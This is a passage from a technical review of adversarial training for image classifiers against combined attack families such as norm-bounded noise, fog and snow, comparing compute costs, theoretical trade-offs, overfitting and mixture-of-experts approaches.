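$$C_{\max} = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} S_k, \qquad C_{\text{avg}} = K + \sum_{k=1}^{K} S_k, \qquad C_{\text{alt}} = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k S_k$$

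If the alternating scheme is equally likely to choose each family, the average scheme uses exactly K times as much compute, even when the families take different numbers of steps. The max scheme uses slightly less than the average scheme. This count excludes the time needed to generate fog and snow, and the forward passes the max scheme uses to compare final losses.

In 2019, Kang and colleagues took at least 192 Nvidia V100 GPU-hours to adversarially train one model on ImageNet-100. If that figure is for ten attack steps, the average scheme over L-infinity, fog and snow would take about 576 GPU-hours, and about 1,120 with elastic warping. Newer chips reduce these hours but should leave the ratios about the same. Calibrating attack sizes through specialists also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training a model for each candidate size. The ten candidate sizes for Gabor noise alone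 would take at least 1,920 GPU-hours.

### Measured times for 21 families

Wang and colleagues timed ten epochs of fine-tuning on their 21 attack families and averaged the times over three datasets. The average scheme, which builds every attack at every step, took 47,241 seconds (about 13 hours). Random choice, which builds one attack per step, took 2,387 seconds (about 40 minutes). The average scheme therefore took 19.8 times as long, close to the factor of 21 expected when each family is equally likely to be chosen. PCGrad, which also builds every attack at every step, took 47,824 seconds.

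CAS took 2,408 seconds, about a twentieth of the average scheme's time and only 1% more than random choice. Its rewards use losses from batches that the trainer has already attacked, so choosing the next attack family adds almost no compute. The 1% is surprisingly small because CAS also trains on the unattacked images, which should add about 9% to the gradient count with ten attack steps. Perhaps the other methods trained on unattacked images too, or the attacks had many more than ten steps.

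### What alternating gives up

Drawing attack families at random saves compute by showing the network each family less often. In the CIFAR-10 runs, fog had 1/36 of the total weight. If a scheme draws families in proportion to these weights, ten epochs over 50,000 training images include about 13,900 foggy images, compared with 500,000 under the average scheme. Most of the photographs therefore never appear in fog. Fog also appears at irregular intervals, and any given run of 100 batches has a 6% chance of containing none.

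The extra attacks raised average accuracy very little. On all three datasets, the average scheme finished within half a point of random choice, and PCGrad beat random choice by at most 1.7 points. This may be because training on related families, such as snow, partly makes up for the missing fog attacks.

But a weighted average could hide a large loss on one attack. If fog accuracy fell by ten points, the CIFAR-10 average would fall by less than 0.3. Union accuracy would be more sensitive, and in the earlier comparisons on three norms, random choice scored 1 to 5 points below the max scheme. A trainer who cares about the union would have to weigh that loss against cutting the gradient count by almost two thirds.

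### Fine-tuning a model that is already robust

Starting from a published norm-robust model instead of random weights, as Croce and Hein did with E-AT, also saves compute. With ten attack steps, three epochs of alternating training need 33 gradients per training image, compared with 1,100 for 100 epochs. On CIFAR-10, replacing full training with three epochs of fine-tuning lowered union accuracy by only 0.2 points for E-AT and by 1.8 points for the max scheme.

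Adversarial fine-tuning has to start from a model that is already robust. Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi (2022), in *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓp Threat Models*, note that an ordinarily trained network remains non-robust after adversarial fine-tuning. They also object that E-AT depends on a model already trained with multi-step attacks. If no such model exists for the dataset, the trainer has to train one first, which adds to the total compute.

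Three epochs may also be too few for training against many attack families. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy on SVHN was unstable for about the first six epochs with every method they tested, and settled by the tenth. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was still fluctuating after 20 epochs.

Fine-tuning probably also explains much of CAS's compute advantage on *MultiRobustBench* (2023). Wang and colleagues give the training compute in PFLOPs, here meaning 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations. The other methods include manifold regularisation, which aims to keep outputs stable around each image, and perceptual training, which trains on perceptual attacks.

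| Network | Other method | PFLOPs, other method | PFLOPs, CAS | Average score, other method | Average score, CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | MNG-AC | 621.0 | 52.4 | 63.5 | 61.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Perceptual training | 457.0 | 94.8 | 58.5 | 57.2 |
| ResNet-18 | Manifold regularisation | 39.0 | 28.3 | 58.7 | 61.9 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | E-AT | 6.0 | 6.2 | 52.2 | 51.9 |

CAS used about a twelfth as much compute as MNG-AC and a fifth as much as perceptual training, and scored slightly lower than both. It used no less compute than E-AT, which also fine-tunes. Like CAS, MNG-AC attacks each batch with only one family, so building fewer attacks can't explain the twelvefold gap. The length of training is a more likely cause.

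Wang and colleagues do not state whether the CAS figures include training the starting model. If 52.4 PFLOPs covers only ten epochs of fine-tuning, then 100 earlier epochs at the same compute per epoch would add 524 PFLOPs, bringing the total close to MNG-AC's. CAS saves compute for someone who can download a robust model, but the saving may be small if the starting model has to be trained first.

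### Fewer steps, or noise in place of attacks

A trainer can also shorten the attacks, or avoid most of them. Patil and colleagues measured both options on CIFAR-10 in 2021, using one Nvidia P100 GPU and a union of three norms. Their own method, SNAP (Shaped Noise Augmented Processing), is the one that trains on L-infinity attacks and adds random noise shaped to match L2 attacks. These runs all lasted 50 epochs:

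| Training | Minutes | Clean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average scheme, 50 steps | 4,217 | 84.8% | 40.4% |
| Average scheme, 10 steps | 956 | 86.7% | 38.9% |
| Average scheme, 2 steps | 232 | 88.4% | 22.0% |
| Multi steepest descent, 50 steps | 1,693 | 81.7% | 47.0% |
| Multi steepest descent, 10 steps | 342 | 83.6% | 33.3% |
| L-infinity PGD, 10 steps | 177 | 82.8% | 15.7% |
| L-infinity PGD with SNAP | 199 | 82.3% | 33.5% |
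| L-infinity TRADES, 10 steps | 258 | 80.0% | 21.4% |
| L-infinity TRADES with SNAP | 280 | 78.8% | 40.8% |
| L-infinity, 1 step | 47 | 85.7% | 13.2% |
| L-infinity, 1 step, with SNAP | 69 | 84.2% | 30.8% |

(TRADES is a variant of adversarial training with separate loss terms for clean accuracy and for robustness.)

Cutting the number of steps from 50 to 10 reduced the average scheme's time by more than three quarters and its union accuracy by only 1.5 points. Multi steepest descent lost almost 14 points for a similar reduction in time, possibly because it needs more steps to handle three norms at once.

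The table also shows that counting gradients can underestimate training time. By that count, the average scheme over three norms should take three times as long as L-infinity training at ten steps, but it took 5.4 times as long. Slower L1 steps or less efficient code could explain the difference. The program that draws the fog could add a similar overhead.

SNAP relies on a side effect of L-infinity training. In an ordinary network, the L1 and L-infinity attacks spread over nearly all of the roughly 3,000 directions in which a CIFAR-10 image can change. After L-infinity training with TRADES, the attacks for all three norms fell mostly within about 250 directions. Patil and colleagues argue that because the attacks are so closely aligned, suitably shaped noise can extend the protection from one norm to the others.

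The noise adds little compute because SNAP adjusts its shape only once every ten epochs. For each adjustment, SNAP attacks a fifth of the training images with ten L2 steps, averaging over four random draws of noise. This takes 8 gradients per training image, about 7% of the 110 needed for ten epochs of L-infinity training. Patil and colleagues report an overhead of about 10%, but SNAP added the same 22 minutes in all three 50-epoch comparisons, which lengthened the single-step run by 47%.

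TRADES with SNAP matched the union accuracy of the 50-step average scheme in a fifteenth of the training time. The union accuracy of 50-step multi steepest descent was 6 points higher than that of TRADES with SNAP, but training took six times as long. On ImageNet, SNAP raised a ResNet-50's union accuracy from 12.6% to 32.4% and increased training time by 5%, from 3,590 to 3,756 minutes on four GPUs.

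All these union figures are for norm-bounded attacks. Patil and colleagues also tested ordinary image damage, where accuracy was 75.6% without SNAP and 75.3% with it. They did not test adversarial fog or snow.

### Single-step training for a union

Replacing ten attack steps with one would cut a specialist's gradient computations from 11 to 2. But it risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. When Sriramanan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against single-step L1 attacks, its final accuracy was 89.9% on clean images and 0.0% under a strong L1 attack.

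Their remedy, NCAT, changes the attack's objective and increases its size gradually. Let X be a whole batch of images, Y their labels and Δ the changes to them. The attack maximises

$$L\big(f_\theta(X+\Delta), Y\big) + \lambda\,\big\|f_\theta(X+\Delta) - f_\theta(X)\big\|_*$$

where f gives the network's scores before it converts them to probabilities. The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it rewards attacks that change the scores in different ways across the batch. If the scores of two images both change by (1, 0), the nuclear norm is about 1.41. If one changes by (1, 0) and the other by (0, 1), it is 2. The training loss also contains this term, so the network learns to keep such changes small.

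With this objective alone, accuracy under L1 attacks still ended at 1.2%. It reached 55.5% when Sriramanan and colleagues also raised the L1 limit steadily from 0 to 12 during training.

To train against the union of the three norms, NCAT chooses between L1 and L-infinity attacks with equal probability. Its update uses both clean and attacked copies, so each batch needs about three gradients. Over five runs it averaged 80.5% clean accuracy and 42.5% union accuracy, about the same as E-AT. A version that attacked every batch with all three norms took three times as much compute and had a lower union accuracy of 40.4%. If a robust starting model is available, three epochs of E-AT take less compute than 100 epochs of NCAT. Otherwise, NCAT avoids the compute needed for multi-step training.

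Sriramanan and colleagues developed and tested this training scheme on norm unions, so it is unclear whether it would work with fog. A single-step attack works well only if the loss is nearly linear over the allowed set, which is less likely with fog because it changes the pixels far more than faint noise does. A fog version would probably need several steps, although the trainer could still increase the fog gradually.

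### The cost of testing

Testing costs more as the list of attacks grows, even if training does not. An alternating scheme can train on 21 families for the price of one, but measuring its union accuracy means attacking the test images with all 21. If family k has E sizes, S steps and R random restarts, each with subscript k, a full test needs

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} E_k\, S_k\, R_k$$

gradients per image. Patil and colleagues used three norms at one size each, with 100 steps and ten restarts, which makes 3,000. They tested only 1,000 images, yet that takes as many gradients as about five epochs of ten-step training on CIFAR-10.

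In Kang and colleagues' experiments, one 200-step evaluation on ImageNet-100 took one GPU-hour. Testing a model against L-infinity, fog and snow attacks at all six calibrated sizes would therefore take 18 GPU-hours, much less than the 192 needed to train it. But their case study covered 87 models and 87 attacks. At the ImageNet-100 rates, testing every model against every attack would take about 7,600 GPU-hours, and training the models would take about 16,700.

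In the preprint *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026), an independent researcher, calls exhaustive testing of unions of attacks computationally prohibitive because the compute needed grows with the number of attacks times the number of strengths. He says *MultiRobustBench* uses nine attacks at 20 strengths, or 180 runs per model. At one GPU-hour each, those runs would take almost as much compute as training the model, though runs on the small CIFAR-10 images take much less. Testing one family can also require more than one attack. *MultiRobustBench*, for example, measures perceptual robustness as accuracy under two different perceptual attacks together.

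An image that the model misclassifies under L-infinity noise already counts as an error in union accuracy, so the tester can skip it when running fog and snow. If the model classifies 40% of images correctly under the noise, the later attacks need at most 40% of the compute it would take to run them on every image. Skipping images means the tester doesn't get separate accuracies for fog and snow, which would show where the model is weak.

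## Why training on one family can lower accuracy on another

A combined model usually resists each attack less well than a specialist does, even when the trainer uses the extra compute to attack every image with every family at every step. There are three possible reasons. The attacks may destroy different evidence about the label, so that no classifier could withstand them all. Such a classifier may exist, but updates for one family may undo progress on another. Or the network may learn to resist every attack on its training images and still fail on new ones.

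### Attacks that no single classifier can withstand

Tramèr and Boneh call two attack families mutually exclusive perturbations if no classifier does better than guessing on average over the two. (Wang and colleagues credit the concept to Kang and colleagues, but it comes from Tramèr and Boneh.) Write R with subscript k for the error rate of classifier f under family k, and C for the number of classes. The definition is:

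$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_1(f) + R_2(f)\big) \ge \frac{1}{C} \quad \text{for every } f$$

With two classes, the right side of the formula is 50%, which is the error rate of random guessing. With ten classes, random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so the formula no longer gives the error rate of guessing. This doesn't affect the proofs, which use only two classes.

The proofs also use artificial data. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak ones:

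$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0 \end{cases} \qquad x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here N(yη, 1) is a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, and α is a constant. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but together they are informative. For example, if d = 400 and α = 2, each weak feature has a mean of only ±0.1, but their sum has a mean of ±40 and a standard deviation of 20, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time.

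An L-infinity attack of size 0.2 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.1 to −0.1, but it barely changes the strong feature. An L1 attack of size 2 can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but it can lower the sum of the weak features by at most 2. Two simple classifiers then have these accuracies:

| Classifier | Unattacked | L-infinity | L1 | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
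| Sign of the strong feature | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.1% | 49.7% |

Each classifier is an excellent specialist, and neither reaches 50% on average. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no other classifier can exceed 50% either. Consider two attacked inputs:

- The true label is +1, and an L-infinity attack has shifted the weak features. The strong feature still looks like class +1, and the weak features now look like class −1.
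- The true label is −1, and an L1 attack has flipped the strong feature. The strong feature now looks like class +1, and the weak features still look like class −1.

The two inputs come from exactly the same distribution, so a classifier cannot tell which attack it is facing. If it answers +1, it is right about one and wrong about the other. Let a be the probability that it answers +1 on inputs of this kind, and b the probability that it answers +1 on the reverse kind, where the strong feature looks like −1 and the weak ones like +1. With equally common classes:

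$$\text{acc}_\infty = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + 1 - b), \qquad \text{acc}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(b + 1 - a), \qquad \text{acc}_\infty + \text{acc}_1 = 1$$

The average is therefore 50% under these two particular attacks, and stronger attacks could only lower it.

The same argument works for other pairs of norms whose exponents satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1 with p below 2, such as L4/3 and L4. It does not cover L2 and L-infinity, but Tramèr and Boneh cite an earlier proof of a trade-off between those two on data from two concentric spheres.

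### How exclusion depends on attack size

Two families can exclude each other at one pair of sizes and be compatible at another. In an appendix, Tramèr and Boneh reduce the L-infinity limit from 2η to 1.5η and raise the L1 limit from 2 to 3. With α = 2, at least 200 weak features and a strong feature that is right 97.7% of the time, this classifier has a union accuracy of at least 65%:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{sign}\left(3\,\mathrm{sign}(x_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{2}{\sqrt{d}}\, x_i\right)$$

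When the strong feature is right, the total inside the brackets favours the true label by 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. An L1 attacker who flips the strong feature lowers this total by 6. Pushing that feature further gains nothing, because the classifier uses only its sign, and the rest of the L1 budget has little effect on the weak features. The L-infinity attacker can also lower the total by 6 by shifting all the weak features. Either attack leaves an average margin of about 1, so the classifier is still right on about two thirds of the inputs.

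The smaller L-infinity limit makes this possible. The attack can no longer make the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other, so those features still provide some evidence of the class.

### Hiding the strong feature by moving it

Rotations and shifts move features without changing their values. To model them, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid and assume the attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49. The strong feature also varies a little in their model, with mean y and standard deviation 1/α.

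The attacker swaps the strong feature with a weak one that happens to look like the strong feature of the wrong class. Weak features vary widely, so there is usually one like this among 48 of them. The real strong feature is then only a slightly unusual value among many weak ones, where it is hard to detect. The result looks almost exactly like what the L1 attack produced, an input with its strong feature flipped.

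The imitation's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so any classifier's average error under L-infinity noise and rotation is at least 1/2 minus a term of order 1/√N.

Tramèr and Boneh also estimate the limit for a case with α = 2, N = 49 and at least 200 weak features. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is wrong at most 8% of the time under L-infinity noise. One that uses only the weak features outside the 49 positions is wrong at most 5% of the time under rotation. But any single classifier is wrong at least about 42.5% of the time on average over the two attacks.

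Real photographs are less restrictive than the artificial distributions in the proofs, at least at the perturbation sizes tested on CIFAR-10. The jointly trained models averaged more than 60% accuracy there, compared with 10% for guessing. Tramèr and Boneh describe their artificial distributions as much simpler than real data, and suggest only that current networks may learn superficial statistics with similar properties. The proofs show that the data alone can cause a trade-off, but not how much of the measured accuracy loss it causes.

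### What a proof for fog would have to show

The proofs by Tramèr and Boneh do not cover fog or snow, and neither Kang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues prove a comparable result. The argument above does show what such a proof would need. Take two equally common classes, dogs and cats. Let D₁ be the total variation distance between foggy dogs and noisy cats, and D₂ the distance between noisy dogs and foggy cats. This distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. For any classifier:

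$$\text{average accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{D_1 + D_2}{4}$$

If both distances were 0.2, no classifier could average more than 60% accuracy. If both are 1, the limit is 100%, so the argument doesn't rule out any level of accuracy.

To prove exclusion this way, someone would have to find fog and noise sizes at which foggy pictures of one class look nearly the same as noisy pictures of the other. Such a match seems unlikely if the fog leaves the picture readable. Fog thick enough to hide much of a dog also lowers the contrast of the whole photograph, and noise of 4/255 does not do this to a photograph of a cat. A classifier could in principle recognise the fog first and then use whatever evidence of the class remains. Very thin fog would be harder to recognise, but it would also leave most of that evidence in place.

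Human vision supports the same conclusion. People recognised most of the images with adversarial snow in 2023 tests by Kang and colleagues, and noise of 4/255 is hard for people to see. But PGD had optimised that snow against networks, so snow optimised against people might fool them more often.

A weaker trade-off is still possible, because standard training may not find a suitable classifier even if one exists. Kang and colleagues report that, in one of their comparisons, almost every adversarially trained model did worse than an undefended model on ordinary simulated fog and on changes in brightness and contrast. Perhaps adversarial training on other attacks makes networks rely on features that need strong contrast, which fog reduces. If so, training on fog as well might recover the lost accuracy by changing which features the network learns.

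### Updates that undo each other

Even if one set of weights could withstand both families, training might not reach it. Wang and colleagues analyse a model that trains on family p, arrives at weights θ₁, and then trains on family q. Write R with subscript p or q for the expected loss under the worst attack in that family. The average of the two is:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_p(\theta) + R_q(\theta)\big)$$

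The question is how far training on q can move the weights before this average gets worse. Let Δθ be the movement, g the gradient of the average at θ₁, and H the matrix of its second derivatives there. A second-order expansion gives:

$$\Delta R_{\text{avg}} \approx g^{\top}\Delta\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\, \Delta\theta$$

Training on q moves the weights against the gradient of R with subscript q. If ψ is the angle between that gradient and g, the first term equals −‖g‖‖Δθ‖cos ψ. The second term can't be larger than half the largest eigenvalue of H times the squared length of the movement. Together:

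$$\Delta R_{\text{avg}} \lesssim -\|g\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\cos\psi + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

The right side is negative, and the average therefore improves, as long as ψ is below 90 degrees and

$$\|\Delta\theta\| < \frac{2\,\|g\|\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

The numerator measures how quickly the average loss falls in the direction of the update. It is small when g is small or when the update points far from the direction that would lower the average loss fastest. The eigenvalue λ measures how sharply the loss surface can curve upwards. On a sharply curved surface, even a short step in a good direction can go too far.

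A network with only two weights shows how this works. Suppose the gradients for the two families are (−0.5, 1) for p and (1, 0) for q, so g = (0.25, 0.5), and λ is 2. The safe distance is then 0.25:

| Distance moved | Change from the slope | Largest change from curvature | Largest total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.025 | +0.010 | −0.015 |
| 0.25 | −0.063 | +0.063 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −0.125 | +0.250 | +0.125 |

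At a distance of 0.10, the average loss improves, but the loss on p rises by 0.05 while the loss on q falls by 0.10, as estimated from the slopes alone. The bound therefore guarantees improvement only in the average, not in each family. Union accuracy could fall during a step that satisfies the bound, for example if p is noise and already limits union accuracy.

The model can also forget p when the two gradients do not oppose each other. If training on p has converged, the gradient for p is zero at θ₁, so g is half the gradient for q and the angle is 0. The safe distance is then the length of q's gradient divided by λ. Beyond that distance, the loss on p may rise faster than the loss on q falls, because the weights have moved too far from where p's loss was lowest.

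### How far the drift bound can be trusted

To derive the bound, Wang and colleagues assume that each image has a single worst attack, which changes smoothly as the weights change, and that the average loss has continuous second derivatives near θ₁. They also assume that the surface curves upwards in at least one direction, and that the movement follows q's gradient at θ₁ and is short enough to ignore higher-order terms. They note that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a longer movement may still be harmless.

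The bound assumes a short movement, but Wang and colleagues use it to explain why training for several epochs on one family, then several on the next, fails. Such training takes many steps, during which the gradient changes direction. Their result is consistent with excessive drift, but the bound does not predict how large the loss should be. They suggest estimating the gradient, the angle and the curvature from small batches, and treating the estimates only as guidance because of sampling noise.

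PCGrad removes the conflicting parts of the gradients, so it tests more directly whether opposing gradients matter. In Wang and colleagues' comparison over 21 families, it beat plain averaging by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. Conflicts within single steps therefore seem to lower accuracy only slightly. However, PCGrad cannot help where every direction that improves accuracy on one family lowers it on another.

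Opposing gradients can also occur when training is working correctly. At any minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the two families' losses sum to zero, so they point in exactly opposite directions unless both are zero.

Wang and colleagues separately prove that CAS converges, with an expected squared distance from the best weights that shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. But the proof largely assumes away the conflict between families. For every mix of families that CAS uses during training, it requires

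$$\langle \nabla L_t(\theta),\, \theta - \theta^{*} \rangle \ge \mu\,\|\theta - \theta^{*}\|^2$$

where L with subscript t is the expected loss for the mix at step t, θ* is one fixed set of weights and μ is a positive constant. If the gradient is continuous, this can hold only if every mix has its minimum at θ*. And if the mixes vary enough, each family's own gradient must be zero there, so no family has to give anything up for another. The proof also needs a learning rate that shrinks over time, while the experiments used a fixed one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is idealised for deep networks.

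### Joint training that fits the training images only

If conflicting updates were the main obstacle, the network would struggle to resist both attacks even on its training images. Kang and colleagues found the opposite in 2019. They trained ResNet-50 models on ImageNet-100 with the max scheme, pairing L-infinity noise with L2 noise, L1 noise or elastic warping. One set of runs used L-infinity noise of size 8 and elastic warping of size 4:

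| Network | L-infinity, training images | Elastic, training images | L-infinity, validation images | Elastic, validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, seed 1 | 90% | 89% | 35% | 74% |
| ResNet-50, seed 2 | 89% | 90% | 47% | 44% |
| ResNet-101 | 90% | 91% | 49% | 46% |

A seed sets the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. The network did not train on the validation images.

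All three networks resisted both attacks on about 90% of the training images, so the updates for the two attacks were compatible enough for one network to fit both. On validation images, the networks' accuracy under L-infinity noise was 35% to 49%, while the best network trained only against L-infinity noise in the 2019 calibration reached 66.9% against noise of the same size.

Part of the gap between training and validation accuracy may come from weaker attacks during training. Kang and colleagues drew each training attack's size at random between 0 and the limit, and used fewer attack steps than in testing. If the training accuracies were measured on those attacks, they would be higher than accuracies at the full size. But validation accuracy also fell as the ResNet-101 run went on, which a difference in attack strength wouldn't explain. Falling validation accuracy is the usual sign of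 overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training images that don't help on new ones.

The two ResNet-50 networks differed only in their random seeds, yet one was much better under elastic warping and the other under noise. Because the seeds differed by 30 points on elastic warping, the single ResNet-101 run is weak evidence about the effect of network size. The ResNet-101 scored 2 points higher than the second ResNet-50 on each attack, and Kang and colleagues conclude that the larger network still overfits.

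### Where joint training worked

Small attacks caused no such loss. For L-infinity and L2 noise, the UAR scores of the joint models can be set beside those of specialists trained at the same sizes. The last three columns average the scores on six families that none of these models trained on, including fog and snow:

| L-infinity and L2 sizes | L-infinity score: joint | L-infinity score: L-infinity specialist | L2 score: joint | L2 score: L2 specialist | Untrained: joint | Untrained: L-infinity specialist | Untrained: L2 specialist |
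|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 300 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 60.2 | 60.1 | 33.6 | 30.7 | 33.3 |
| 2 and 600 | 62.8 | 59.8 | 72.5 | 71.6 | 41.0 | 36.9 | 40.0 |
| 4 and 1200 | 72.9 | 72.1 | 81.2 | 82.0 | 46.9 | 42.3 | 46.8 |
| 8 and 2400 | 80.0 | 82.6 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 50.8 | 42.2 | 50.7 |
| 16 and 4800 | 81.5 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 87.7 | 50.9 | 37.5 | 50.5 |

At the two smallest pairs of sizes, the joint model beat each specialist on its own attack family. At the largest pair, it scored 7.6 points below the L-infinity specialist on L-infinity noise.

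At every size, all three of the joint model's scores, including the one for L-infinity noise, are within 1.2 points of the L2 specialist's. This is probably because the L2 copy had the higher loss on nearly every image, so the max scheme rarely trained on L-infinity noise. If so, the shortfall on L-infinity noise at the largest sizes comes from this imbalance rather than from overfitting.

This would also explain why adding a second family hardly improved resistance to the untrained ones. The best average score rose from 50.7 with L2 training alone to 50.9 with joint training, which Kang and colleagues estimate takes twice the compute. Models trained only on L-infinity noise did worse on the untrained families as the attack size used in training grew beyond 4, even though their scores on L-infinity noise mostly kept rising. At size 32, their average on the untrained families had fallen to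 31.8.

The other two pairs did worse. Joint training on L-infinity and L1 noise scored below L1 training alone at the same size, especially with large attacks. Joint training on L-infinity noise and elastic warping never matched the elastic score of a model trained only on elastic warping at size 2.

None of the pairs included fog or snow, although Kang and colleagues trained specialists against both. The version of the paper that introduced those attacks lists the same three pairs. Wang and colleagues later trained on fog and snow together with norm-bounded noise, but they report accuracy only on test images, so their results cannot show whether the networks fitted the training images much better.

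### Overfitting to images and overfitting to the attack

A network can also overfit to the procedure that builds the attacks. Tramèr and Boneh saw this on CIFAR-10 with their L1 attack, which at each step changes only the pixel values with the largest gradients and ignores the rest. When they kept the ignored share constant during training, the model overfitted and did not become robust in general. They solved this by drawing the share at random between 80% and 99.5% for each attack. A fog attack with a fixed number of steps and a fixed step size might need similar variation.

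Early stopping is the standard remedy for overfitting to training images, but it did not remove all of the accuracy loss in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments. They set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images to decide when to stop training, and their joint models still fell short of the specialist reference.

Later theory shows that fitting attacked training images perfectly need not hurt accuracy on new ones. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) study a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how much attention to give each one. In their artificial data, one patch carries a signal that depends on the class, and the others contain only random noise. They prove that adversarial training can bring the loss on attacked training images close to zero while the error on new attacked images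 stays small. Earlier work had proved this effect, called benign overfitting, for adversarially trained linear classifiers and two-layer networks.

Whether the overfitting is benign depends on the strength of the signal and the size of the attack. With τ for the attack size, d for the number of values in a patch, SNR for the ratio of signal to noise and c for a constant, the error on new attacked images is at most:

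$$\exp\left(-c\, d\, \mathrm{SNR}^2 \left(1 - \frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|}\right)^2\right)$$

Suppose c·d·SNR² is 8. Without an attack, the bound is 0.03%. An attack half as large as the signal raises it to 13.5%, and an attack nine tenths as large raises it to 92%, which guarantees almost nothing.

Zhang and colleagues describe three ranges of attack size. Under small attacks, training proceeds much as it would on clean images. Under moderate attacks, the network fails to learn which patches matter and behaves like a linear model, but can still generalise well. Under large attacks, the error on new images becomes significant. They report that experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet agree with the theory. They also cite a less favourable result from Hao and Zhang (2024), who found that linear regression fitted to noisy data becomes more sensitive to small input changes, which raises its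 error under attack.

Joint training on ImageNet-100 similarly gave good results for small attacks and poor ones for large attacks. But Zhang and colleagues consider one norm-bounded family at a time, so their theory does not explain why adding a second family would make overfitting worse.

Joint training may overfit because no feature that the network can learn withstands both attacks. The network can still lower its training loss by memorising images, as Tramèr and Boneh suggest. Overfitting would then be a symptom of a conflict in the data. Training on many more images could help show whether this conflict or a shortage of images is the cause. If the cause is a shortage of images, the gap to the specialists should shrink as the training set grows. If the attacked classes overlap, as in the artificial examples, part of the gap will remain however large the training set.

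## Measured losses when weather-like and norm-bounded attacks are combined

How much a model loses by training on fog as well as noise depends on the comparison. One option is to compare it with a specialist, which gives a gap for each family k:

$$\text{gap}_k = \text{acc}_k(\text{specialist for } k) - \text{acc}_k(\text{combined model})$$

The other is to compare it with the same model before it trained on the new family:

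$$\text{change}_k = \text{acc}_k(\text{after}) - \text{acc}_k(\text{before})$$

Suppose a model trained only against L-infinity noise has 50% accuracy under noise and 15% under fog, and further training on both brings it to 45% under noise and 60% under fog. It loses 5 points under noise and gains 45 under fog, so adding fog seems to do little harm. But if a model trained only on fog reaches 80% under fog, the combined model is still 20 points below it.

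In CAS, average accuracy on the three norms rose by about 22 points on CIFAR-10, even with eighteen other families in training, because the starting model had trained on only one norm. The norms therefore lost nothing on average by the second measure, which compares against the starting model. The first measure is unknown because Wang and colleagues give no specialist accuracies for their 21 families.

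### Fog and snow against their specialists

*Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* (2021) compares combined models with fog and snow specialists on CIFAR-10. The norm-bounded attacks have limits of 1.0 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity, and the combined models train on fog and snow as well as the norms:

| Training | Accuracy under fog | Accuracy under snow |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attacks | 40.3% | 32.1% |
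| The two norm specialists | 16.8% and 20.9% | 30.6% and 34.4% |
| Fog specialist | 88.4% | 48.6% |
| Snow specialist | 61.5% | 82.7% |
| Max scheme, all families | 60.8% | 53.0% |
| Average scheme, all families | 59.4% | 49.6% |
| Mixture of experts, all families | 65.2% | 62.0% |

The max and average schemes score 28 to 33 points below the specialists. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments with L-infinity noise and rotation, the max model was only 7 points below the rotation specialist under rotation. The max scheme still scores about 20 points above an ordinary model under each kind of weather.

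The snow specialist does slightly better under fog than either joint scheme, even though it never trained on fog. Training on one kind of weather therefore helps a lot with the other. The norm specialists are at most about half as accurate as the ordinary model under fog, which fits Croce and Hein's finding that their E-AT model did worse than an ordinary one under fog. Under snow, the norm specialists do about as well as the ordinary model.

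These weather effects are much simpler than the ones Kang and colleagues built. The fog has two parameters and the snow has one, so an attacker could not thicken the fog over just one part of the image. If every test image had the same settings, the test measured robustness to simulated weather, not to an attack, and the gaps under adversarial fog could be quite different.

### Keeping one expert per family

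One response to these losses is to keep a separate network, or expert, for each attack family. A mixture of experts runs these networks on the same image and combines their predictions, usually with weights that another network, the gate, computes for each image. Training the fog expert does not change the noise expert's parameters, so updates for one family cannot undo progress on another.

The result then depends on how well the system weights the experts. Suppose the fog expert gives the true label a probability of 0.9 on a foggy image, and two norm experts give it 0.1 each. If the fog expert has a weight of 0.8 and the norm experts 0.1 each, the mixture gives the true label a probability of 0.74. With equal weights, the probability falls to 0.37, and a wrong label may win.

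The mixture would match the specialists if its gate always chose the right expert. In the table above, it beats the max scheme by 4.5 points under fog and 8.9 under snow, which closes only about 16% and 30% of the gaps to the specialists. An attacker may also be able to fool the gate.

A mixture of experts makes it easier to add an attack family, since the trainer can build a new expert without changing the old ones. But memory use grows with each expert, and so does compute per prediction if every expert runs on every image.

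### MultiRobustBench and the competitiveness ratio

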